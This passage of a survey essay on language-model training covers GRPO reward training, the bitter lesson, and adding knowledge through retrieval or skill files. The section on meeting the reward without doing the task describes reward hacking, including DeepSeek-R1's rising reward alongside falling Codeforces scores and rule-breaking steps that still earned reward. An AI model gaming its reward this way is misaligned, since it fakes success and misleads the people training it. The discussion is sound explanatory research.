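| Difficulty | Solved within 1,024 tries |
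|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After training with GRPO, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 tries, even though it had trained only on problems of difficulty 3 or lower. It first got better at single replacements, so a researcher who stopped early would have seen only a sharpening of existing skills. Valid combined steps started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single replacements by about round 12,500.

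The researchers compared this with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first with fine-tuning but soon levelled off, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and nine failures. Using the values in the earlier table, the step's total advantage is 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −3.5, so GRPO makes it less likely, whereas fine-tuning on the successes would make it more likely.

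The team got a similar result with an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, trained to simplify logic circuits. After reward training, 16 tries were enough for it to find valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 tries before. The learned shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one kind of circuit that had never required them in training.

This is the clearest evidence that outcome rewards can build procedures that a model did not have in usable form. But the designers chose a task in which short rules combine neatly into longer ones. The result also depended on pretraining, since changing how often the pretraining chains shortened strings affected which shortcuts the model later found.

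### Adding a few worked solutions

In June 2026 Cai and colleagues tried to help models with problems on which every attempt fails. They tested five models with seven or eight billion weights on competition mathematics. Before each round of training, they sampled 256 answers to every problem to measure its difficulty for that model. They then picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, half just within reach and half just beyond it, and fine-tuned the model on worked solutions written by a stronger model. Then they trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this procedure three times.

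Averaged over the models, ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by half a percentage point, which agrees with Yue's finding. The new method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. Cai and colleagues present this as a success for reinforcement learning with a curriculum, but the method also includes worked solutions, and the comparison with ordinary training doesn't show how much each part contributed. Worked solutions to about 60 problems seem to be a small addition to millions of graded attempts. They complement the easy examples that Ran-Milo and colleagues recommend, since both help the model produce some right answers that can be rewarded.

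### Reachable answers and better formatting

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues examined what training changes inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder for all versions of the model, so each feature kept the same meaning across versions. Most researchers train a separate one for each version, which makes the versions hard to compare.

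Reward training on a small Qwen model mainly changed about ten features in its late layers. The features it strengthened were related to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks around an answer, not to the content of the problem. Artificially strengthening such features in the original model reproduced about 80% of the improvement. Much of that improvement came from marking answers so that the grader could find them. The share of answers with the required marks rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and the share that were both marked and correct rose from 5.0% to 17.5%.

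Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. A study that ends early can therefore miss an improvement in reasoning, as in the rewriting task.

The team also collected 29 grade-school word problems that another small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each from the untrained version, and it solved all 29. This fits the view that training sharpens existing abilities, but the problems were easy for the model even before training. It solved them on 23.5% of single tries and 60% of the time within four tries. With only 29 cases, up to about 10% of such newly solved problems could still have been out of the untrained model's reach. The experiment also provides little evidence about problems as hard as those in the rewriting task.

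### The first two tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) fixed the first two tokens of a response and let the base model, which had no reward training, write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public, the best opening was a period with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This opening raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 42% to 78%, slightly higher than the 75% scored by a version with reward training. Some other openings doubled the length of responses but lowered accuracy, so extra length alone can't explain the gain.

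The researchers found the openings without looking at correct answers. They tried 20 openings that the model was already likely to write and kept the one after which its sampled answers most often agreed with each other. Reward training also made the chosen opening much more common, raising its probability from 14% to 65% for Olmo.

"Okay" works because it opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and retrained the model. Opening with "Chicken" then raised its score to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. In another version, they also put "Okay" in front of questions. After "Okay", the model now wrote a question of its own, and its score fell to 0.2%.

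The researchers changed the data and retrained the model, so their result is strong evidence that some of the reasoning that appears under reward training comes from examples developers supplied earlier. It also weakens the case for calling such training goal-only.

### One token in 25

The second October paper suggests that the opening is only part of the explanation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards, and its single-try score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the responses, but replaced its preferred next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed.

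This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35%. Simple rules for inserting "Wait" did not reproduce the rest, and neither did using the untrained model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. The trained model's choices at those points were better, not just more confident.

The mixture also kept more of the original model's variety. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. So reward training can make a model more accurate while making it miss some approaches that would have worked, much as Yue and colleagues argued.

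Zhang and colleagues describe the training as adding "a few decisions", but the mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per response. Knowing which token to change in every 25 is a considerable skill, just as a strong chess player is more skilled than a weaker one who would think of most of the same moves.

The experiments suggest that short reward training mostly helps a model use what it learned from text. With longer training, a model can combine steps it already knows into solutions it would almost never have produced before. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek's 671 billion, so they may underestimate what longer training of larger models can do. Whether training creates a new skill or makes an existing one more reliable may not matter much to someone who needs a right answer on the first try. It matters more to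 a developer deciding whether to pay for more attempts or for better examples, because GRPO has no correct answers to reinforce if the model never succeeds at a task.

### Meeting the reward without doing the task

A reward can also strengthen behavior that nobody wanted. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this reward hacking "a pervasive failure mode". DeepSeek's training data, for example, included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random earns the reward a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning it writes first. Luck tends to average out over many attempts, but a habit of ruling out silly-looking options would earn extra reward without any knowledge of science. In the rewriting task, a program checked the final result exactly, but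 some of the model's attempts reached the right symbol through steps that broke the rules and still earned the same reward as valid ones.

DeepSeek measured a case of gaming while training R1. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, the company used a second network to score how helpful a response was. It had trained this network on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another of its models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that as training against these scores continued, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

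For mathematics and programming, the company used exact checks instead of scoring networks. It therefore left out material it couldn't grade reliably, such as mathematical proofs. The checks also took work to build. For more than 7,000 programming contest problems, the team had a language model write test cases. It then discarded tests that correct programs failed and chose tests that caught mistakes in incorrect ones, which required problems that someone had already solved.

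DeepSeek also tried rewarding the reasoning steps as well as the answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether it was right, and the model being trained could exploit flaws in a network that graded the steps. For tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable reward, they went back to examples that people had annotated and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred training steps.

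## Have systems with less built-in knowledge won?

Sutton expects general methods to overtake systems that rely on human knowledge in the long run, so we can't tell whether he is right from a list of past winners. Learning curves, which plot a system's error against the number of training examples or the amount of computation, are more useful. Comparing them can show whether built-in knowledge only lowers the error at the start or also changes how fast it falls.

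### Curves that cross

Error often falls roughly as a power law,

$$\text{error} \approx A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where n is the number of examples, A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. In an invented example, a structured system has an error of n^(−0.20) and a general one has an error of 4n^(−0.35):

| Examples | Structured system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.8% | 79.8% |
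| 1,000 | 25.1% | 35.7% |
| 10,300 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 100,000 | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3% | 3.2% |

The curves cross near n = 10,300, where n^0.15 equals 4, so structure would help a researcher with 1,000 examples and hinder one with a million. The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the general system's exponent were 0.30 instead of 0.35, the curves would cross at about a million examples.

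Towell and Shavlik's DNA networks crossed in this way on splice junctions. Vision transformers, used in image recognition, are a much larger case. They cut a picture into patches and let every patch draw on every other, without the convolution that Wilson and Sutton discuss. They set new records once they had trained on more than 300 million images, according to Nottingham's newsletter post *the bitter lesson six years on*.

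But the two systems' error curves don't have to cross. If structure halves the error and leaves the scaling exponent at 0.35, the general system will always need about seven times as many examples to match the structured one. Structure is then worth having whenever it takes fewer resources than the extra data. If structure makes the error fall faster as examples are added, the structured system's lead keeps growing.

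### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's board-game programs are the best-known evidence for Sutton's view, because the company took out more human knowledge with each new version.

| Program | Human knowledge removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written rules for judging most positions | Beat Lee Sedol, a Go champion, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made descriptions of the position | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
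| AlphaZero (2017) | Tricks that rely on the symmetry of the Go board | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, as an aid to looking ahead | Matched AlphaZero at chess and also played 57 Atari games |

The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network started out far ahead, but the self-taught one passed it within about a day and ended up stronger.

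AlphaGo Zero improved through a loop between its network and a tree search. In each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The search used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's chosen move and the eventual winner, which made later searches better too.

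Marcus objects that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, mainly because DeepMind's programmers gave it the tree search along with the rules. He points out that the company's earlier Atari program had no tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He assumes that this program would have played Go badly, and infers that some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its extra built-in structure.

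DeepMind's measurements support his point about search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the network's preferred move. Elo ratings are used to predict expected scores, and a gap that large implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

In 2018 Marcus thought that one system for both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero is partial evidence against this, because it handled both after its designers had removed machinery. It learned to predict the consequences that mattered for play (the reward, the likely winner and the next good moves) instead of using the rules to work out where a move would lead. Its internal description of a position did not have to resemble a board. But MuZero still had some innate machinery,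 since DeepMind supplied the tree search, convolution and a list of legal moves in the current position.

Marcus's argument weakens DeepMind's claim of a blank slate more than it weakens *The Bitter Lesson*, since search is one of the two methods that Sutton recommends. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. Looking ahead is useful in any task where an agent can predict what its actions will do, unlike a trick that exploits the symmetry of a Go board, which works only in Go. The series supports Sutton on this distinction, because DeepMind removed what was specific to one game and kept the general methods.

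But it supports him only for a certain kind of task. Marcus notes that removing structure until a program barely works shows how much structure is enough for that category of problem, but shows less about problems that differ more from it. In Go, chess and shogi, both players can see everything and chance plays no part. Marcus contrasts them with Diplomacy, in which players form alliances and have to work out what others intend.

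### Stockfish and Leela

Later results in chess have been more mixed. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself with a large network. Stockfish, the program AlphaZero had beaten, relied on very fast search and formulas people had written to judge positions. Leela overtook Stockfish in some major computer tournaments in 2019, but Stockfish soon regained the lead.

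According to the blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Stockfish's search was excellent, but its human-written formulas limited how well it evaluated each position. Its developers borrowed Leela's deep learning techniques to train a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best one, then put it inside their existing search.

The small network suits the search because it can judge a position very quickly. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can keep most of the first layer's sums from the previous position and adjust the few that changed. If searching one turn further ahead doubles the number of positions to examine, an engine that is 1,000 times as fast can search about ten turns further, which can make up for a cruder judgement of each position.

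The blog post is only half right to treat Stockfish as a counterexample to *The Bitter Lesson* and to claim that the program's team "utterly rejected scaling laws". The developers did choose a smaller network, and their search contains many hand-designed rules for skipping unpromising moves. But they replaced the human account of what makes a position good, which is exactly the kind of knowledge Sutton expects to be outperformed. They also test proposed changes to the search by having versions of the program play each other in thousands of games, and they use the results to decide which human ideas to keep.

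Stockfish is better evidence that a general method doesn't need a large network everywhere. Leela uses its computation to evaluate each position well, while Stockfish evaluates many more positions. Human engineering helped Stockfish use the same computer more efficiently, and the program also runs on a phone.

### Programming contests

OpenAI made a more recent comparison using language models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 model prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained o1-ioi further with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and its staff designed a procedure for choosing which of the model's programs to submit.

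The procedure split each problem into the subtasks that earn separate points, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote 256 test inputs, which the system used to group programs that gave identical outputs. The system then ranked the groups with a scoring formula whose weights the staff had tuned on earlier contests. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants had.

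OpenAI later tested o3, which had far more reinforcement learning, without this procedure. The ratings come from simulated contests on Codeforces:

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | – |
| o1-ioi, no selection procedure | 1,807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2,092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2,724 | 395.64 |

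The IOI score of 156 is the expected result of submitting 50 randomly chosen programs. A gold medal required about 360 points. On Codeforces, the full procedure added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, and the simple rule about public tests accounted for 285 of those points.

o1-ioi scored 362.14 points without any selection procedure when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. It had therefore written enough correct programs for a gold medal but could not pick them out. The o3 model often checked its own programs. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program that was likely to be right, alongside a faster solution, and compared the two programs' results. Nobody had programmed it to do this, although its pretraining text probably contained many people's advice on testing code.

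OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-designed strategies. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the two systems differed in much more than the selection procedure. OpenAI trained o3 with considerably more computation, and the version that took the IOI test also had newer training data. The paper gives no score for o3 with the full procedure, so the procedure might have helped o3 too. OpenAI also still used a selection rule chosen by people, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation.

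More training can outweigh a large gain from hand-designed rules. On Codeforces, o3 scored 917 points higher than o1-ioi did without the procedure, more than twice what the procedure had added. A developer who expects a much better model within months therefore has little reason to spend those months refining a way to choose among the old model's answers.

Hand-designed selection can still help a team that can't train a better model get more out of the one it has, even if the next model makes that selection unnecessary. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination of mass sampling, grouping and ranking with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest.

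### Proteins and molecules

In science, examples are often much scarcer than in games or programming, because each one may require a laboratory experiment or a long calculation. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes in 2020, had well under 200,000 experimentally determined structures to learn from. Its designers built in a good deal of geometry. One part of the network updates its estimates for pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. Another part treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and produces the same shape however the whole protein is rotated.

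AlphaFold 3, from 2024, kept the groups of three but dropped the rigid pieces and the guarantee about rotation. It starts with random positions for all the atoms and gradually refines them, and DeepMind taught it about rotation by showing it randomly rotated examples. The old design was too specific for the new task, because the program now also had to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which don't consist of amino acids. The change was not mainly due to more data, since the number of known structures had grown only moderately.

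Removing this knowledge caused errors. In one set of tests, about 4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions contained parts with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. The program also tended to predict orderly shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. To correct this, DeepMind added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so the new program learned some of the older design's knowledge from examples.

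AlphaFold 3 differs from its predecessor in too many ways to isolate the effect of symmetry. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. The networks in the study predicted a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise obtain from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. The study compared equivariant networks, which are built to follow this rule, with unconstrained networks, which have to learn it.

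Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four types of network, with different amounts of built-in symmetry, on up to 34 million molecules. They enlarged each type until it filled the memory of one graphics processor. Error followed a power law in every case, with a larger exponent for networks with more symmetry. The lead of the equivariant networks, which have symmetry built in, therefore grew with scale. It grew both per arithmetic operation and per hour of training, even though equivariant networks use graphics processors less efficiently. Within a single design, more detailed geometric features also made the error fall faster.

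Simpler ways of supplying the same knowledge helped less. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry, much like one of Abu-Mostafa's hints, did not seem to give the same benefit as building the symmetry into the network. Averaging an unconstrained network's predictions over several rotated copies of a molecule lowered the error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged.

These results contradict the common belief that design changes only the height of a learning curve. They also seem to conflict with *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). Kreiman, Bai and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer only the type and coordinates of each atom, plus properties of the whole molecule such as its charge. Their largest model had a billion weights and, on some measures, was about as accurate as a physics-based network trained with the same data and amount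 of computation.

The transformer had also learned some physics. Its attention scores, which measure how strongly one atom affects the network's description of another, fell with distance r roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. Electrostatic forces and energies fall off in the same two ways. To test whether the network could find such a law reliably, Kreiman and colleagues made artificial data in which the energy between two atoms was

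$$E(r) = \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \in \{1, 2, 4\}$$

and estimated α from the trained network's attention scores. With little data and a small model, the estimates were in the right order but well off the true values. They moved closer as the data and the model grew.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh avoided transformers because they found plain ones unstable when scaled up for this task. Their unconstrained network instead passed messages between neighboring atoms, and it got worse as they added layers. Kreiman and colleagues added no physics to stabilize training, but they did train in two stages, first on rounded targets and then on exact ones. A poor scaling exponent for one unconstrained design doesn't show that all such designs scale badly, and a transformer that matches a physics-based network at one budget could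 still fall behind at a larger one.

The two studies also concern different kinds of assumption. Rotational symmetry is exactly true of an isolated molecule, so no amount of data will contradict it. Many physics-based networks also ignore atoms beyond a fixed distance, often 6 to 12 ångströms, which is only a convenient approximation. The transformer's early layers learned a similar range without having it built in, but its later layers attended to more distant atoms when an atom had few neighbors. Building in an exact law is therefore much less risky than building in an approximation, which may limit the network once it has enough data to learn something better.

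### A symbolic program on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test learning from very few examples, so they ought to favor systems with built-in structure. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. Case and Danger's purely symbolic system, AlexNot, searches for the short program that best compresses the examples, with help from pattern-matchers based on Chollet's core priors.

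AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC scored 24.03% in 2025, though possibly on different puzzles. The combination probably did better than either system alone, but by how much is uncertain.

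Scores on public puzzles can poorly predict scores on hidden ones. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes another symbolic solver, which completed 110 of the 400 public puzzles (27.5%) in the original ARC test but only 2.5% of a hidden ARC-AGI-2 set.

General models score far higher. On the same public set as AlexNot, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports 85.28% for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, inside a 350-line program that lets it write and run code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the final hidden puzzles and that the winner reached 91.25%. Even a network trained from scratch with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard, slightly above AlexNot and NVARC combined.

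Yet the leading systems contain a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. Most of this engineering helps a general model try out ideas and check them, and little of it concerns objects, counting or geometry.

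The setup around a model matters just as much on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of small games with unstated rules. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard setup, 81.2%.

Marcus sees the recent results as a success for his side. GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked, and Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But a general model wrote these notes itself, so they are another case of the learned symbol use that Browning and LeCun expected. AlexNot is a closer match to built-in symbols, because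 its designers supplied the concepts. Its advantages are its very low cost and human-readable reasoning.

### When each side has won

Systems with less built-in knowledge have won most clearly where a computer can produce or check answers easily and exactly. In Go, chess and programming contests, more computation allows more practice, and the human knowledge built into the losing systems was approximate, such as formulas for judging a chess position or weights for ranking programs.

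Few organizations have such a clear measure of success. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, has suggested that companies could train agents on good results alone, without understanding their own procedures. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* responds that most companies struggle to define a good result, and that people learn to game whatever measure a company chooses. A general learner could game it too.

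Built-in knowledge has worked best when it is exactly true, such as rules for how rotating a molecule affects its properties, or when the user has little computing power. Stockfish on a phone and AlexNot at a fraction of a cent are examples of the second. Built-in knowledge also helps when data are scarce, but only if the task stays the same. AlphaFold 3's designers gave up some built-in knowledge to cover more kinds of molecule.

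A developer can often check which case applies before choosing a design, by training both kinds of system at several sizes and comparing the slopes. Kreiman and colleagues accurately predicted the performance of a transformer with 306 million weights using transformers with up to 90 million. But developers can predict where two curves will cross with far less certainty than they can predict either curve. In the invented example, changing one exponent by 0.05 moved the crossing from about 10,000 examples to about a million, so a developer who can collect 100,000 would choose a different system in each case.

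## What telling a trained model something achieves

Most organizations that use AI start with a model that someone else designed and pretrained. It lacks information they have, such as this month's prices or the steps for closing the accounts. They can supply this information by training the model further or by including it in the model's input.

### Three ways to add a fact

Developers can add new facts to a trained model by fine-tuning it on questions with their answers, or by continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text of new documents, often in many rewordings. Retrieval supplies facts without changing the weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and puts them into the model's context, the text it can read while it answers.

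Retrieval did better in early comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2023 that it gave more accurate answers than continued training, both for facts from the original pretraining text and for new ones. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned new facts slowly through fine-tuning and, as they learned them, made more errors about things they had known before. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites several studies with similar findings.

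Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. When the training text described each person in only one wording, a model could reproduce the biographies but mostly failed to answer questions about them, even after training on questions about other people. Models answered much better when the text contained several versions of each biography.

Suppose the only text about Anna Lee is "Anna Lee studied chemistry, moved to Leeds and joined a bank." Training makes the model more likely to predict "bank" after those exact words. It can do this by linking "bank" to either "moved to Leeds" or her name, and nothing in a single wording favors the name. If the model relies on the link to Leeds, it will fail on a question such as "Where does Anna Lee work?", which doesn't mention Leeds. If the training text also includes versions that put the bank first or leave out Leeds, her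 name is the only clue that comes before "bank" in every version.

According to *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it that "B is A". Models generalize much better from facts in their context, where both names are available at once.

### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models already knew at most about 6% of these facts. In one example, the researchers taught a model that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked it which drug targets proteins that the embryo expresses.

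After training, the models recalled between 97% and almost 100% of the single facts, but correctly answered between 5% and 18% of the two-step questions. If a two-step question required only recalling two facts correctly, they should have answered about 95% of them.

A network processes a question through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to identify IGFBP3 early enough for later layers to look up the drug. Dai and colleagues suspected that training had stored the facts in layers where the model could recite them but not use them in a further step. To test this, they copied the model's internal representation of the starting term ("embryo" in the example) from one layer to another, which added no new information. With the best pair of layers, one model's score on the two-step biomedical questions rose from 11% to 54%.

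This is good evidence that much of the missing knowledge was in the network but in the wrong place. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers needed the right answers to find the best layers. Ordinary training often doesn't fix the problem either, because once a model can recite a fact, the loss is close to zero and the gradient is too small to change much else. Dai and colleagues therefore added a training target that makes a middle layer's representation resemble a deeper layer's. This improved two-step answers in all four models tested and nearly doubled the score of one.

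### Rewording or retrieval

Continued training can work well with enough rewording. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages using seven fixed prompts, such as requests for a case study or a teacher's explanation. They trained a model with seven billion weights on the rewrites, then asked it questions without showing it the passages. A model trained on five rewrites per passage, the number used in an earlier project, got 58.2% of the questions right, compared with 70.7% for 27 rewrites. They went up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or about 120 million tokens in total, which is 4,000 times as much text as they started with.

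Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model will answer. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one. If retrieval adds 2,000 tokens to each question, training on 120 million tokens takes roughly as much computation as reading the retrieved text for 180,000 questions, not counting the work of writing the new versions. A company with a popular product could reach that number quickly, but a small laboratory probably never would.

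In 2026 retrieval was still the usual way to add knowledge from a particular collection of documents. *DKL* (2026), by researchers at IBM and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, calls it the "de facto method." One reason is that continued pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. *DKL* works around this by training the version of the model from before it learned to follow instructions, then merging the new weights with those of the finished model.

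Retrieval works only if the model recognizes that it needs to look something up, and *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) notes that models often fail to do so when they know just enough to give a confident wrong answer. Tang and colleagues also describe a project called Active Reading, in which small models trained on reworded text did better on a set of factual questions than models that had the full source text available as they answered.

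Ovadia's result therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Retrieval makes more sense for facts that change often, since anyone can edit a document without retraining the model. Training is more attractive when the same stable material comes up constantly or when users need the model to combine many facts, although Dai's results mean that developers should test separately whether the model can combine them.

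### Written procedures

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skill files, borrows a distinction from psychology between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A model can't deduce this month's prices, but it can often work out a procedure, so a written procedure may add little.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help AI agents. It used 84 tasks in 11 fields, each with human-curated skill files and a program that checked the result. The files could explain how to approach a type of task but couldn't contain the answer to the task being tested. The agents attempted every task with and without the files. In a third condition, most of the agents had to write their own procedure before starting.

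Over 7,308 runs, the curated files raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 41%. The gain was only 4.5 points in software engineering and 6.0 in mathematics, but 41.9 in manufacturing and 51.9 in healthcare. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, because the web contains far more about programming than about tasks like combining clinical records from different sources. This fits Rogers's argument that learning from samples misses rare cases. With the files, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without them.

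Files that the agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. Some were too vague to help, with advice such as "use pandas for data processing" (pandas is a common programming library) but no details on how to do so. In specialized fields, agents often didn't recognize that they needed a special procedure.

A later version of the benchmark, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), has 87 tasks and tests 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Curated files improved every combination's score, by 4.1 to 25.7 points and by 16.6 on average. Agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with files they wrote themselves than with no file, a worse result than in the earlier version. They spent effort on writing the files, sometimes never opened them afterwards, and sometimes followed confidently worded advice that was wrong.

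Length also mattered. Compact and standard-length files added about 19 and 21 points, while the most comprehensive added 0.7. Writers of these files should therefore focus on details that an agent can't infer, such as an unusual file format, and leave out general background.

### Which gains and losses are real

Agents did worse with a file on 16 of 84 tasks in the first version and 13 of 87 in the later one. Li and colleagues found that such files often prescribe one "correct" method without specifying when it takes too much computation for the task. For example, a file on scheduling exams recommends a method that would need about 245,000 yes-or-no variables for a problem with only 24 blocks of exams, while the benchmark's own solution uses a search that needs much less computation. Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill includes a statement of when a procedure applies and when to stop,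 which the agent must otherwise work out for itself.

But many of the apparent losses could be due to chance. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, whether or not it has a file. If researchers run it three times with the file and three times without it, the file will appear to do harm in about 34% of such comparisons. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalyzed 8,769 runs and found statistically reliable gains on 30 of 83 tasks and reliable losses on none.

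That doesn't prove the files are harmless, because with so few runs the analysis could detect only losses larger than about 24 to 30 points on a task. Zhang and Long also picked out the combinations of agent and task that seemed to do worse with files. On runs they had set aside, those combinations again scored lower with files, by 6.9 points. Some files probably do harm, but counting the tasks with lower scores doesn't show which ones.

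They also found that three tasks accounted for 17% of the total gain, and that in each one the skill file supplied a requirement missing from the instructions. One task was to find how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate. Three ways of measuring gave about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometers, and the grader accepted only the middle figure. Only the skill file specified the map projection that produces that figure. Without these three tasks, the average gain is still 15.3 points, down from 17.6.

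### Finding the right file

In SkillsBench, the agent starts with a handful of files that suit the task. In April 2026, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested what happens when it has to search a collection of 34,198 files from public sources. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were as follows:

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Curated files, with an order to read them all | 55.4% |
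| Curated files, to read if it chose | 51.2% |
| Curated files mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| The whole collection, including the curated files | 40.1% |
| The whole collection without the curated files | 38.4% |
| No files | 35.4% |

About three quarters of the benefit disappeared when the agent had to find the right files itself. Its best search method put only about 65% of the right files among its top five results. Agents also ignored useful files that were directly available to them. When Claude could choose which files to read, it read all the curated ones in only 49% of its runs.

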